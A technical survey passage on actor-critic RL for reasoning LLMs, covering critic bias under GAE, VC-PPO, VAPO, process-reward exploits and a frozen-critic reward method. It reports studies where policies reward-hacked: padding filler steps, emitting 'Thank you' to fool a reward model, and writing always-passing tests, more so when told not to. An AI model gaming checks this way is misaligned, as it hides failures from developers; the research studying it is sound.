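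PPO is less exposed to this problem. It changes the probabilities of tokens that the policy wrote and never searches for the token or prefix that the critic rates highest. Its critic can learn from real results, whereas TD3's critic learns from its own prediction for the next state, using experience collected by older policies. Still, PPO with a low λ raises the probability of whichever sampled tokens lead to the most overrated prefixes. If the critic also learns from its own predictions, PPO has the main parts of the feedback loop that Fujimoto and colleagues described.

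### Predictions that training never checks

Some errors persist because the critic never trains on the states where they occur. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found such errors in methods that build a simulator from recorded data and train the policy on short simulated runs starting from recorded states. When they replaced the simulator with the true environment, the score of a leading method fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on one Hopper dataset and from 87.7 to 7.2 on the corresponding walker dataset. Researchers had generally blamed these methods' failures on inaccuracies in the simulator, but if that were the cause, the scores should have risen.

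Sims and colleagues traced the failure to states that a run can reach only on its last step. No run continues from these states, so training never corrects the critic's predictions there, yet those predictions serve as targets for earlier states. In a simple two-dimensional environment, they cut runs from 30 steps to 10. The policy improved for about 25 epochs, then started to move towards these last-step states, and after about 160 epochs its performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary last-step state regardless of the reward. Correcting the predictions at 0.4% of states prevented the failure.

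PPO on complete answers doesn't have this problem. Every prefix the critic scores to compute an advantage comes from an answer with a known result, so the critic can train on that prefix too. The risk returns if developers stop answers early and let the critic score the last prefix.

### Training a language model on unfinished answers

*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called AC2 to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs of up to 50,000 tokens. AC2 takes a prefix from a stored answer, samples 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens and compares the critic's predictions at their ends. This is GAE with λ = 0, except that each step is a long chunk of text instead of a single token. AC2 subtracts the mean of the 16 predictions from each one as a baseline, so any error that all the endpoints share cancels.

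AC2 relies on the critic for a problem only after the critic's recent errors have fallen below set thresholds, both on that problem and overall. The policy must also have solved the problem at least once. Until then, AC2 completes every continuation and uses the real scores. After a problem qualifies, AC2 still completes all the continuations about a quarter of the time to check the critic. Without these checks, the critic would learn mainly from its own predictions on that problem.

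The model's best score on a benchmark of 60 problems was 20.6%, compared with 18.5% for GRPO. Without the checks, training was slightly less stable and the best score was 18.7%, so a partly self-trained critic didn't cause a collapse here. One likely reason is that the chunks are long, so a result needs at most five steps to travel from the end of a 50,000-token answer to the beginning, instead of the thousands needed at one token per step.

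Two other changes did more harm. In a version without the regular checks, Wen and colleagues stopped requiring the critic to be accurate on each problem and kept only the overall threshold. The score then fell from 13.6% to 13.1% between steps 30 and 40, while a comparable run that kept that requirement reached 15.3%. At that point, only 18% of the sampled problems met the requirement.

Shortening the chunks to 2,000 tokens made little difference for the first 50 steps, but the score later peaked at 16.6% and then fell to 13.6%. Based on the bias formula, this may be because a shorter chunk usually changes the true chance of success by less, so a critic error of the same size is more likely to reverse the ranking of two continuations.

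## A documented failure: answers that shrink because the critic is wrong

In March 2025, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance reported that PPO had made a reasoning model worse. Soon after training started, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy on competition mathematics fell. They traced the failure to the critic and proposed two repairs, together called VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO). Their measurements support much of this explanation, but the link between the critic's errors and the shorter answers is an inference.

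### How the answers collapsed

The policy was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned it on a few dozen examples of long reasoning, then trained it on past AIME problems and some artificial ones. A verifier checked only the final answer and returned 1 if it was correct or −1 if it was wrong. The value of λ was 0.95.

The critic began as a copy of a reward model, which was common practice. But a reward model is trained to score only finished answers, and it tends to mark unfinished ones down for being incomplete. A critic should predict the score the finished answer will get, so if the policy nearly always solves a problem, the prediction should be high from the first token.

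Yuan and colleagues plotted the critic's predictions and the resulting advantages against position in the answer. Earlier tokens had lower predictions and higher advantages. In GAE, every rise in the prediction is a positive residual, so PPO credited tokens simply because the answer was becoming more complete.

### Which steps are shown and which are inferred

| Step in the explanation | Evidence |
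|---|---|
| The verifier doesn't prefer short answers | Inferred from how it works |
| The critic's predictions rise with position | Measured |
| They rise because a reward model underrates unfinished answers | Inferred from how reward models train |
| Early tokens receive inflated advantages | Measured |
| Inflated early advantages shorten the answers | Inferred |
| Shorter answers lower accuracy | The two fell together |
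| A better starting critic prevents the collapse | Tested |

The verifier doesn't directly reward short answers, but the length limit may favor them indirectly. Runs had a limit of 8,000 or 16,000 tokens, and an answer cut off before its final result would presumably score −1. That would discourage very long answers, but it doesn't explain why answers kept shrinking while accuracy fell. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that a penalty for drifting from the original model can also discourage long answers, because it adds up over the tokens, but Yuan and colleagues had set this penalty to zero.

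The weakest step in Yuan and colleagues' argument is that inflated advantages make the model favour early tokens and therefore write shorter answers. An inflated advantage at position 50 raises the probability of whatever token the policy wrote there, whether the answer is long or short. If the critic's error depends only on position, it is the same for every token the policy could have written at that point, so most of its effect cancels, as a baseline's does.

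The same critic could shorten answers in two other ways. First, at λ = 0.95, PPO favours ending an answer if the critic undervalues unfinished answers.

The other possibility is that the critic responds to how complete an answer looks. Suppose its prediction rises steadily by a total of 1 over every answer. That is 0.005 per token in a 200-token answer and 0.0005 per token in a 2,000-token one. At λ = 0.95, GAE sums about 20 tokens' worth of these rises, so a first token that leads to the short answer has an advantage of about 0.1, compared with 0.01 for one that leads to the long answer. PPO would favour the short answer even if both were equally likely to be correct. At λ = 1, the average advantages would be equal in that case.

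Yuan and colleagues tested neither possibility, but a second ByteDance paper, *VAPO*, reports that a model that collapsed in the same way answered questions without reasoning first. This is consistent with a critic that scores text higher when it looks nearly finished.

The drop in accuracy is easier to explain, since the model needed its long reasoning to solve these problems. But length alone is a poor guide to quality. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) found that one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 6,953 tokens on AIME answers it got right and 14,576 on those it got wrong. Difficult problems probably account for much of this gap, because they produce both longer answers and more wrong ones.

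### A rival account of answer length

Fatemi and colleagues argue that, even without a badly initialised critic, PPO favours longer answers when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. At λ = 0.95, the last residual, which contains the reward, adds a total of about 20 times its own size to the advantages of a long answer's tokens, regardless of the answer's exact length. Many implementations then average over those tokens, so the average penalty for a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens is a tenth of that for a wrong answer of 200 tokens.

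To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer scored −0.5, so the true advantages were all zero. The policy's loss still fell as the answers grew. The growth probably came from the algorithm, though the correlation doesn't establish that the falling loss caused it.

This account predicts that answers in VC-PPO would get longer, because wrong answers scored −1 and most early answers to such hard problems were probably wrong. Instead, they got shorter. Fatemi and colleagues' derivation assumes that the critic's predictions change little from token to token and that the last residual has the same sign as the reward. A critic copied from a reward model may not meet these conditions, because its scores can be on a different scale from the verifier's.

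### The two repairs

Value pretraining is a warm-up in which the critic trains alone, with λ at 1, on answers from a fixed policy. Yuan and colleagues recommend continuing until the critic's loss and explained variance are both "sufficiently low", though they presumably mean that explained variance should be high.

The loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic was adjusting to the range of the rewards in the fast phase and, in the slow phase, learning which tokens help. When they started PPO with a pretrained critic, the answers no longer collapsed, which is the best evidence that the original critic caused the failure. But pretraining corrects both the overall level of the predictions and their rise with position, so the experiment can't show which of these errors caused the collapse.

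The second repair is to use separate values of λ: 1 for the critic and a lower one for the policy.

These are the AIME results with a limit of 8,000 tokens:

| Method | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| VC-PPO without separate λ | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 63.0% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 76.6% |

With the limit at 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The gain was limited to mathematics. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GRPO scored 49.4% and VC-PPO 48.8%, and on Codeforces programming problems the two were within 0.2 points of each other. The improvement from 5.6 to 49.0 given in the paper's introduction compares PPO at the shorter limit with VC-PPO at the longer one. With both at the shorter limit, the improvement is from 5.6 to 41.9.

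Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1:

| Policy λ | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% | 48.1% | 11.7% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% | 48.7% | 12.8% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% | 48.3% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 46.9% | 8.4% |

With a pretrained critic, bootstrapping improved AIME accuracy by up to 12.5 points. Even a λ of 0.9, which has an effective horizon of ten tokens, beat a λ of 1. If the critic had been useful only as a baseline, lowering λ would not have helped this much.

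The run "without separate λ" probably used a λ of 1 for both models, because its AIME and GPQA scores are identical to those in the sweep's last row. If so, the rise from 29.4% to 41.9% comes from lowering the policy's λ, and the table doesn't show what happens when a pretrained critic continues training at a λ of 0.95. The table also has no run without value pretraining, although the text says that removing either repair hurts.

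Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic for three different lengths of time and compared the results after 100 steps of policy training. AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suggest that the critic overfitted when pretrained for more than 100 steps. But 100 and 150 steps gave nearly the same results on GPQA, on Codeforces and in the share of AIME problems solved at least once, so the evidence that 100 steps is best is weak. Later groups pretrained critics for much longer and found that this helped.

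### VAPO: both repairs and five more changes

In April 2025, *VAPO* combined the two repairs with five other changes to PPO. The policy was again Qwen2.5-32B, but this time it was not fine-tuned first. Plain PPO still collapsed, scoring 5 on AIME 2024, so the earlier collapse did not depend on fine-tuning with the few dozen examples of long reasoning.

Yue and colleagues then removed each change from the full system in turn:

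| Change removed | What the change does | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | Trains the critic alone for 50 steps | 11 |
| Separate λ | Trains the critic on real results | 33 |
| Length-adaptive λ | Sets the policy's horizon to 5% of the answer's length | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Rewards raising a token's probability by up to 28% per batch instead of 20% | 46 |
| Equal weight per token | Gives long answers more influence on the update | 53 |
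| Imitation of correct answers | Adds a loss that makes every token of a correct answer more likely | 54 |
| Group sampling | Samples 16 answers to each of 512 prompts instead of one to each of 8,192 | 55 |
| None | | 60 |

The first row gives the comparison missing from the VC-PPO ablation. Without value pretraining, the answers collapsed as they had under plain PPO, and the other six changes together raised the score only from 5 to 11. The drops from removing each change separately add up to 123 points, more than twice the full system's gain of 55, because the changes depend on one another. For example, a better λ or clipping limit can't do much for a policy that has stopped reasoning.

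Yue and colleagues compared this with DAPO, a critic-free refinement of GRPO that had scored 50 with the same base model. VAPO matched that score in 60% as many update steps, and its best score in each of three runs was 60 or 61. But the step count doesn't include the compute used to train the critic.

The ten-point lead also overstates the critic's contribution. VAPO took the higher clipping limit and the equal weight per token from DAPO, but it added an imitation loss that a critic-free method could also use. Without that loss, VAPO's lead is only four points. With a fixed λ, VAPO scored 45, below DAPO, so even a pretrained critic helped only with the right λ. Shao and Cheng add that adjusting λ cannot create fine distinctions between steps that the critic's predictions lack.

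### Open-Reasoner-Zero: stable training without the repairs

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* showed that PPO can train the same base model without pretraining the critic or giving it a separate λ. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind FlashREINFORCE, set λ to 1 for both the policy and the critic. Their critic started as a copy of the base model with a random output layer, and they used no penalty for drifting from the original model.

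Reward and answer length rose throughout training for models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The largest scored 48.1 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had trained the same base model with GRPO for ten times as many steps, and that version scored 47.0. Part of the 48.1 may come from a final 100 steps on 13,000 especially hard problems.

A random critic makes very large errors, but these did not shorten the answers. The bias formula explains this, since the critic's errors only add noise at λ = 1. The collapse in VC-PPO therefore probably required both a bad critic and a λ below 1. Yuan and colleagues could have tested this by running their original critic with a policy λ of 1, but they report no such run. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* comes close to this test, although its critic started from random values instead of a reward model.

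Its training setup also limited the harm from a bad start. Each batch contained 8,192 answers, 64 for each of 128 prompts, which averaged out much of the noise. The critic took 12 update steps per batch while the policy took only one, so the critic could catch up quickly.

When Hu and colleagues lowered λ to 0.95, reward grew much more slowly and answer length collapsed. Yuan and colleagues, however, got their worst AIME results with the policy's λ at 1. The difference may come from how the critics were trained. Yuan and colleagues used a pretrained critic and kept its λ at 1 while varying the policy's. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* describes a single λ for both models, so lowering it would have damaged the critic's training as well as the policy's advantages. Neither study tested a lower policy λ with a critic that started from random values but learned with λ at 1.

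Fatemi and colleagues object to λ = 1 for a different reason, claiming that it can push the critic's training targets outside the range of the rewards, especially for early tokens. Hu and colleagues' derivation contradicts this claim, because at λ = 1 the target is exactly R.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* also reports that the critic learned to predict lower values for repetitive text, and credits this with making PPO training more stable than GRPO training. In a comparison with 7-billion-parameter models, GRPO broke down after about 240 steps, with answers becoming repetitive and almost all of them reaching the length limit. PPO remained stable for the full 400 steps.

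The critic probably did not prevent repetition directly. Suppose it predicts 0.6 before the policy starts repeating itself and 0.1 afterwards. If the answer fails, the tokens before the loop have an advantage of −0.6 and those inside it only −0.1, so PPO penalises the text before the loop more heavily than the repetition. If the answer succeeds despite the loop, the earlier tokens have an advantage of +0.4 and the repeated ones +0.9, so PPO reinforces the repetition more strongly. Across many answers, the low predictions can make training more stable by reducing noise, but they don't penalise repetition. The difference from GRPO may also have other causes, such as GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation.

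### A random critic in a phone-operating agent

A random critic did cause a collapse in an experiment where λ was 0.95. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate Android phones on eight tasks, including setting an alarm and clearing browser tabs. The model could take up to 32 actions per attempt, and a second language model judged success from the screenshots and actions.

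With a randomly initialised critic, the policy collapsed immediately. Beechey and colleagues explain that the total reward was always between 0 and 1, while a random critic can predict values outside that range. No reward model was involved, so a new critic can ruin a policy in ways other than underrating unfinished answers. The range of the critic's predictions may be especially important, since restricting it also stabilised training for Qi and colleagues.

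Warming up the critic by training it alone for 30 steps prevented the collapse. Setting the critic's initial prediction to 0.1 everywhere also prevented it and takes much less compute. With a constant prediction, most tokens at first receive almost no credit instead of random credit. The policy also learned faster than with the warm-up, because its training could begin at once. The right constant depends on how often the policy succeeds at first, and Beechey and colleagues still recommend a warm-up in case the initial guess is wrong.

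Beechey and colleagues also studied attempts that ended early for outside reasons, such as a system crash. In theory, PPO should use the critic's prediction in place of the missing result, since the policy might have gone on to succeed. They compared this with assuming that the rest of the attempt was worth zero. The policy learned faster and reached a higher final success rate when they assumed zero.

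A value of zero is usually too low, but if crashes happen at random, it penalises all kinds of behaviour about equally. The critic's error at a cut-off point, however, depends on what the policy has just done, so it can favour one kind of behaviour over another. Zero still encourages the policy to finish quickly, because longer attempts are more likely to crash. This probably matters little when the task is to set an alarm, but it could discourage a reasoning model from writing long answers.

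## Is exploiting the critic a form of reward hacking?

The claim that inaccurate critics invite reward hacking depends on four premises:

1. The critic makes systematic errors, which the policy can exploit repeatedly.
2. Those errors enter the policy update.
3. The policy moves towards overrated prefixes faster than training corrects the critic.
4. The resulting behaviour scores well without solving the task.

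With a sound verifier, the claim fails at the last premise, because wrong answers still score 0.

### Even good critics make systematic errors

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., 2026) measured the errors of an unusually well-trained critic, which had learned from about 563,000 verified answers to mathematics problems. Given a correct and an incorrect answer, the critic scored the correct one higher about 96% of the time, but about 84% of the time when both answers were to the same problem.

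Even so, the critic's scores fell as answers got longer. Once an answer is finished, its true value is its reward, so an exact critic would give every correct answer 1. This critic gave an average of 0.92 to the shortest correct answers but only 0.61 to those near the length limit. Among answers to the same problem with the same result, score and length had a correlation of −0.43.

A critic can learn such a bias even when training works as intended. About 92% of the shortest tenth of answers were correct, compared with 14% of those at the length limit. A critic that can't determine with certainty whether an answer is correct therefore makes smaller errors on average if it takes length into account. This helps only while length and correctness are correlated, and a policy can shorten an answer without making it more correct.

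### How the errors reach the policy

As the bias formula showed, the critic's errors at later prefixes change the average direction of the update only when λ is below 1. The second premise therefore fails for PPO runs that use λ = 1 on complete answers, such as those in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. However, the critic's errors can change that direction at any λ if developers let the critic score unfinished answers or use its predictions as the reward.

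Bootstrapping also limits how much the policy can gain. If the predictions and the reward all lie between 0 and 1, so does GAE's weighted average of them, however many tokens the policy adds. The policy can gain by moving from prefixes the critic rates at 0.5 to prefixes it overrates at 0.7, but it can't collect that 0.7 again for every extra token.

### Can the critic keep up?

New answers tend to correct a critic's overestimates, but whether this happens soon enough depends on how fast the policy and the critic learn. The correction may not have happened soon enough in AC2, whose score fell when it relied on the critic before the critic was accurate on each problem.

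Policies can change very quickly. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a collapse that took five updates. At step 361, the verifier accepted long, highly repetitive answers for the first time, and by step 365 reward and accuracy had dropped sharply. A critic trained once per batch would have had only five updates to adjust. In this case, though, the verifier was wrong, so a critic that kept up would have learned to predict high rewards for repetition.

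Another way to avoid the race is to finish training the critic before training the policy. In *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train the critic on success rates from sampled continuations. The critic then compares several possible next steps from each prefix, and the policy learns from this fixed set of comparisons. The policy can still learn to overuse a step that the critic overrates, but it can't discover new overrated steps because it writes no new answers during training.

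### Higher advantages, lower reward

Exploiting a critic raises the advantages that PPO estimates but not the reward that developers measure, so it looks like failed training. In the earlier example of finishing or checking, a critic that underrated checking lowered the policy's success rate from 60% to 50%. The average reward would fall by the same amount, because the verifier would still score every answer correctly. Accuracy also fell in the VC-PPO experiments when answers became shorter.

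Training can fail for many other reasons. Li and colleagues reviewed 74 of their own runs and counted a run as failed if the policy's choice of tokens became far too predictable or random. Of the 29 runs with several policy updates per batch, 23 failed, compared with 8 of the 45 runs with a single update. They conclude that large, noisy updates cause much of the instability that others blame on the critic, but the runs also differed in batch size, starting model and reward.

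The evidence for critic exploitation would be better if the critic's predictions rose on new answers while the actual rewards stayed flat or fell. If exploitation is the cause, the problem should also disappear when training uses the same critic with λ = 1.

Exploiting the critic can still reasonably be called reward hacking. In both cases, the policy optimises an imperfect stand-in for success and drifts towards whatever the stand-in scores too highly. When λ is below 1, part of each of the critic's predictions also acts as an extra reward that later terms don't cancel. If that extra reward counts as part of the trained reward, critic exploitation can meet the definition in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, because the trained reward rises while the true objective falls. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) also discusses biased credit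 assignment, alongside length bias, as a form of reward hacking.

The case against calling critic exploitation reward hacking is stronger. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a misspecified reward at the expense of the intended goal, and a sound verifier's reward isn't misspecified. Critic exploitation also lowers the score developers are watching, whereas reward hacking produces a good score that hides the failure, so they may keep training the model or even release it.

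Exploiting the critic and exploiting the reward also have different remedies. Setting λ to 1 keeps the critic's errors from misdirecting updates on complete answers, but the policy can still exploit a faulty verifier. Using one name for both problems could lead developers to replace the critic when they should fix the reward.

### Four targets of exploitation

| What the policy exploits | What it gains | Reward during training | Example |
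|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Full reward for a wrong answer | Rises | Writing a test that always passes |
| Reward model | An undeserved score for a finished answer | Rises | Making replies longer but no better |
| Process reward model | Undeserved scores for single steps | Rises | Adding filler steps |
| Critic used for bootstrapping | Undeserved credit for tokens | Stays flat or falls | Skipping a useful check |

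For the first three targets, developers need a separate measure of correctness to notice the problem. Even an accurate check of the final answer can miss problems with the method used to reach it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures, but doesn't claim to have shown, that training with this kind of reward teaches models to guess an answer to a science problem and then verify it. A correct guess earns as much reward as a correct derivation, and giving up earns none.

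### Filler steps and process rewards

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so the policy can collect reward from it many times. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH. The reward combined the verifier's result with the sum of the process scores over all steps.

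The policy became less accurate than one trained on the verifier's result alone. It wrote many more steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one answer to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the rewards added up to about 146, although a correct answer was worth only 1. A sound verifier therefore offers little protection if its score is a small part of the total.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause by taking correct solutions and either adding nonsense steps at the end or repeating a step from the middle. The padded solutions received far higher total rewards than the originals, and a length penalty didn't fix this.

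They proposed two remedies that limit the total:

- **Clip** subtracts a threshold from every score and turns any positive result into 0. With a threshold of 0.9, a step scored 0.97 earns nothing and a step scored 0.2 loses 0.7, so filler can't add to the total.
- **Delta** pays the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so the scores in between cancel.

Gao and colleagues report that both remedies stabilised training in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

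### PURE: is summation to blame?

Cheng and colleagues argue that the main cause is adding up rewards. Reinforcement learning usually defines the value of a step as the sum of the rewards still to come, so every extra step with a positive score makes the answer more valuable. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead of the sum, so the worst step determines the answer's value.

The process reward model was trained on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements of individual steps, and then used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

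| Reward | Average score | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 | – |
| Verifier | 48.3 | Stable |
| Process scores, summed | About 30 at step 80 | Collapsed at step 25 |
| Process scores, minimum | 49.3 | Reward hacking at step 270 |
| Minimum, plus a verifier on 10% of problems | 53.3 | Stable |

Except for the summed run, the scores for trained models come from each run's best checkpoint, so the 49.3 doesn't reflect the hacking that came later. The last method's lead comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems on which it scored 82.5 and the other two each scored 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods' averages are within a point of each other.

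Switching from the sum to the minimum delayed hacking by about 245 steps, which is good evidence that summation caused the early collapse. But summation can't be the whole explanation, because every run that used only process rewards was eventually hacked. The minimum made the reward model's flaws harder to exploit but didn't remove them.

The hacking took three forms:

- With summed scores, the policy wrote out plans and thoughts but never solved the problem. The reward model scored such steps highly, while attempts at a solution risked a low score.
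- With one choice of baseline, answers with more steps received a larger penalty. The policy learned to write everything as a single enormous step.
- With the minimum, the policy eventually wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right, so it scores such a remark without knowing that no solution follows.

None of this required a critic. PURE normally compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Cheng and colleagues also tried using GAE with a critic instead, in a version that included some verifier rewards, and performance was similar. Training was slightly more stable over the last 50 steps, but the forward and backward passes took about 30% longer.

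Another option is to keep training the process reward model as the policy changes, just as PPO does with its critic. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, a method that does this using verifier results. This reduces the risk that the policy starts producing outputs that the reward model can no longer score reliably.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards. Its R1 report explains that it used no neural reward model, either for finished answers or for single steps, because such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have required more computing resources and complicated the process. DeepSeek's objections to the critic were about resource use, tuning and accuracy, so its experience with reward models is not evidence that critics cause reward hacking.

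### When a value estimate becomes the reward

The line between critic and reward disappears when developers use a value estimate as the reward. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, come close to this with a method called CRM. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t contains the first fatal error, given that all earlier steps were sound. The probability that the reasoning is still sound after step t is

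S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

and the reward for each step is the change in its logarithm:

rₜ = log S(t) − log S(t − 1) = log(1 − h(t))

No step can earn a positive reward, so adding filler never helps. Twenty filler steps with a 1% estimated risk each would multiply the final S by about 0.82. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, some other reward models were hacked, with reward rising as accuracy fell. CRM was more robust, and training with it worked about as well as training with a verifier.

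Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from the shaping theorem, but CRM can train without any verifier reward, and the theorem then doesn't protect against errors in the reward model. The shaping bonuses become the entire reward and add up to log S at the final step, so the policy is trained to produce answers that the reward model rates as correct. A very short answer could also score well because it has few steps in which to find an error, much as "Thank you" did with PURE.

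### RFPO: a frozen critic as the only reward

In September 2026, Li and colleagues went all the way. Their method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), uses a critic as the sole source of reward. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter policy and its critic with ordinary PPO and a verifier. After 800 steps they froze the critic, then continued training the policy from its step-700 version without the verifier. The critic's score at the last token served as the reward, and its predictions at earlier tokens served as the baseline:

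Âₜ = r̂ − V̂(sₜ)

This is PPO with λ = 1, so there is no bootstrapping. The policy can exploit the critic only through the reward r̂.

An early run that used the raw score showed reward hacking by any of the definitions above. The policy almost stopped reasoning. Within 100 steps, its answers became 73% shorter and its accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points. By step 230, accuracy had fallen by 32 points in total. Meanwhile, the average score's overestimate of the true success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70.

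To keep the policy from exploiting the critic, Li and colleagues calibrated the critic on 512 verified answers. They estimated how its score changed with length among answers with the same result and subtracted that effect. They then set the reward to 1 if the corrected score exceeded about 0.52 and to 0 otherwise. This reward agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of the calibration answers.

The table compares later runs that all started from the same policy and critic. The policy began at 21.2% on AIME 2026.

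| Reward | Change in answer length | Best AIME score | Final AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, with an ordinary critic | About 0 | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| Raw score | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Score with length correction | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |
| Binary reward, average of three runs | −2% to −7% | 25.7% | 21.2% |

The length correction replaced one exploit with another. It added up to 0.13 to the scores of long answers and subtracted up to 0.11 from those of short ones, so the policy could now raise its score by writing more. By step 250, the policy was stating its answer 68 times per response, up from 1.8, and 91% of responses never finished their reasoning.

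Comparing scores with training accuracy would not have exposed this. The average raw score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate throughout the run, and accuracy in samples of training answers was slightly higher at step 250 than at the start. The damage showed on held-out problems. The peak of 29.2% is also inflated, because it is the best of many evaluations on AIME, which has only 30 problems. Correcting for that selection reduces it to 25.7%.

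The binary reward was much more stable, because an answer earns nothing extra for scoring above the threshold. But the policy still learned to produce wrong answers that passed it. The share of training answers that received a reward began 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points above the true success rate and was 4.5 to 5.4 points above it by step 300. The true rate rose only from about 52% to 53–54%, so most of the increase in reward came from wrong answers.

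Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Moya and colleagues' definition for single answers counts every wrong answer that earned a reward as a hack, but the training run as a whole doesn't qualify because correctness rose slightly. The critic's ability to rank answers also didn't decline significantly over these runs, but the threshold had become too lenient for the new policy. Using the verifier for a random half of the answers reduced the final gap to 1.3 points.

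Li and colleagues conclude that binary RFPO matches PPO with a verifier. After 300 steps, RFPO averaged 41.1% over four benchmarks and PPO averaged 41.8%, but the starting policy already scored 40.0%. Both methods improved so little that the comparison is a weak test of whether a critic can replace a verifier.

RFPO failed when the critic had to judge text unlike its training data. With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% were finished, and the critic's average score was about 0.4 above the true success rate from the start. The policy learned to solve more training problems within the limit, going from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its held-out accuracy at full length fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

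### VRPO: a critic that resists false rewards

A critic can also reduce reward hacking. In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to handle phone calls on a user's behalf. A reward model supplied the reward. Separate tests, in which GPT-4o played the caller, measured how well the policy handled the calls.

One method makes two changes to PPO's critic. A bottleneck limits how much information the critic can use, which makes it less likely to fit accidental details of the reward. Extra training losses keep its internal features tied to the meaning of the text.

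| Training step | GRPO | PPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 250 | 83.6% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| 500 | 48.1% | 81.4% | 88.1% |
| 750 | 39.1% | 52.4% | 85.3% |
| End | 36.2% | 40.1% | 83.8% |

Models trained with GRPO and PPO learned to write longer replies, which the reward model apparently scored higher, while the VRPO model's replies stayed the same length. An ordinary critic only delayed the collapse. VRPO largely prevented it, but its model still finished about two points below its starting score.

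The results in mathematics are more mixed. There, Zhu and colleagues treated the most common answer among several attempts as correct, so many rewards were wrong. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four benchmarks fell from 37.4% to 21.6% with GRPO and 33.9% with PPO, but rose to 41.4% with VRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, only about 42% of the training labels were right, and all three methods lowered its score. PPO lowered it most, to 22.8%, compared with 23.9% for GRPO and 24.9% for VRPO.

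When the critic is only a baseline, the average update still favours whatever the faulty reward favours, and the critic can only reduce noise. When λ is below 1, the critic's predictions replace part of the reward. If the reward wrongly favours long replies and the critic has failed to learn this, it would pass on less of the undeserved reward, making reward hacking less likely. Such a critic is inaccurate by the definition used so far, because it mispredicts the reward, but its predictions may be closer to how good the replies really are.

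### Reward hacking without a critic

GRPO removes the critic but optimises the same reward, so the incentive to hack that reward remains. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems whose grader had a known flaw. The model could define the test function itself, and the grader gave full marks if that function ran without an error, so an empty test scored as high as a correct solution.

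Before training, the model never used this trick. Afterwards, 49.8% of its responses paired a wrong solution with a test that always passed. Another 45.4% contained a correct solution, up from 38.0%, so about 5% of responses were neither correct nor a hack. The hacking rate rose to 53.6% when the instructions explicitly prohibited hacking.

Zhao and colleagues nearly eliminated the hacking without using a critic or repairing the grader. They penalised the model for departing from the original model's behaviour under its default instructions. Hacking fell to 0.2% or less, and accuracy under the training instructions was 44.2%. An ordinary penalty for drifting from the original model also stopped the hacking but reduced accuracy to 40.7%.

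An accurate critic might have made the hacking worse. Suppose the policy has a 45% chance of passing before it writes the empty test and is certain to pass afterwards. A critic that predicts both values correctly gives the tokens of the empty test a combined advantage of +0.55 at λ = 0, so PPO reinforces exactly those tokens. GRPO spreads the credit evenly over the whole response and may take longer to single out the empty test.

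## Ways to make a critic reliable enough to use

In 2026, researchers tried to make critics more reliable by giving them more information, letting them reason, preparing them better and limiting when the policy depends on them. How much each fix can help depends on λ. At λ = 1, a better critic only makes updates less noisy. At lower values, it also reduces bias, and at λ = 0, a sufficiently accurate critic can replace the final reward in much of the training.

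### Showing the critic the solution

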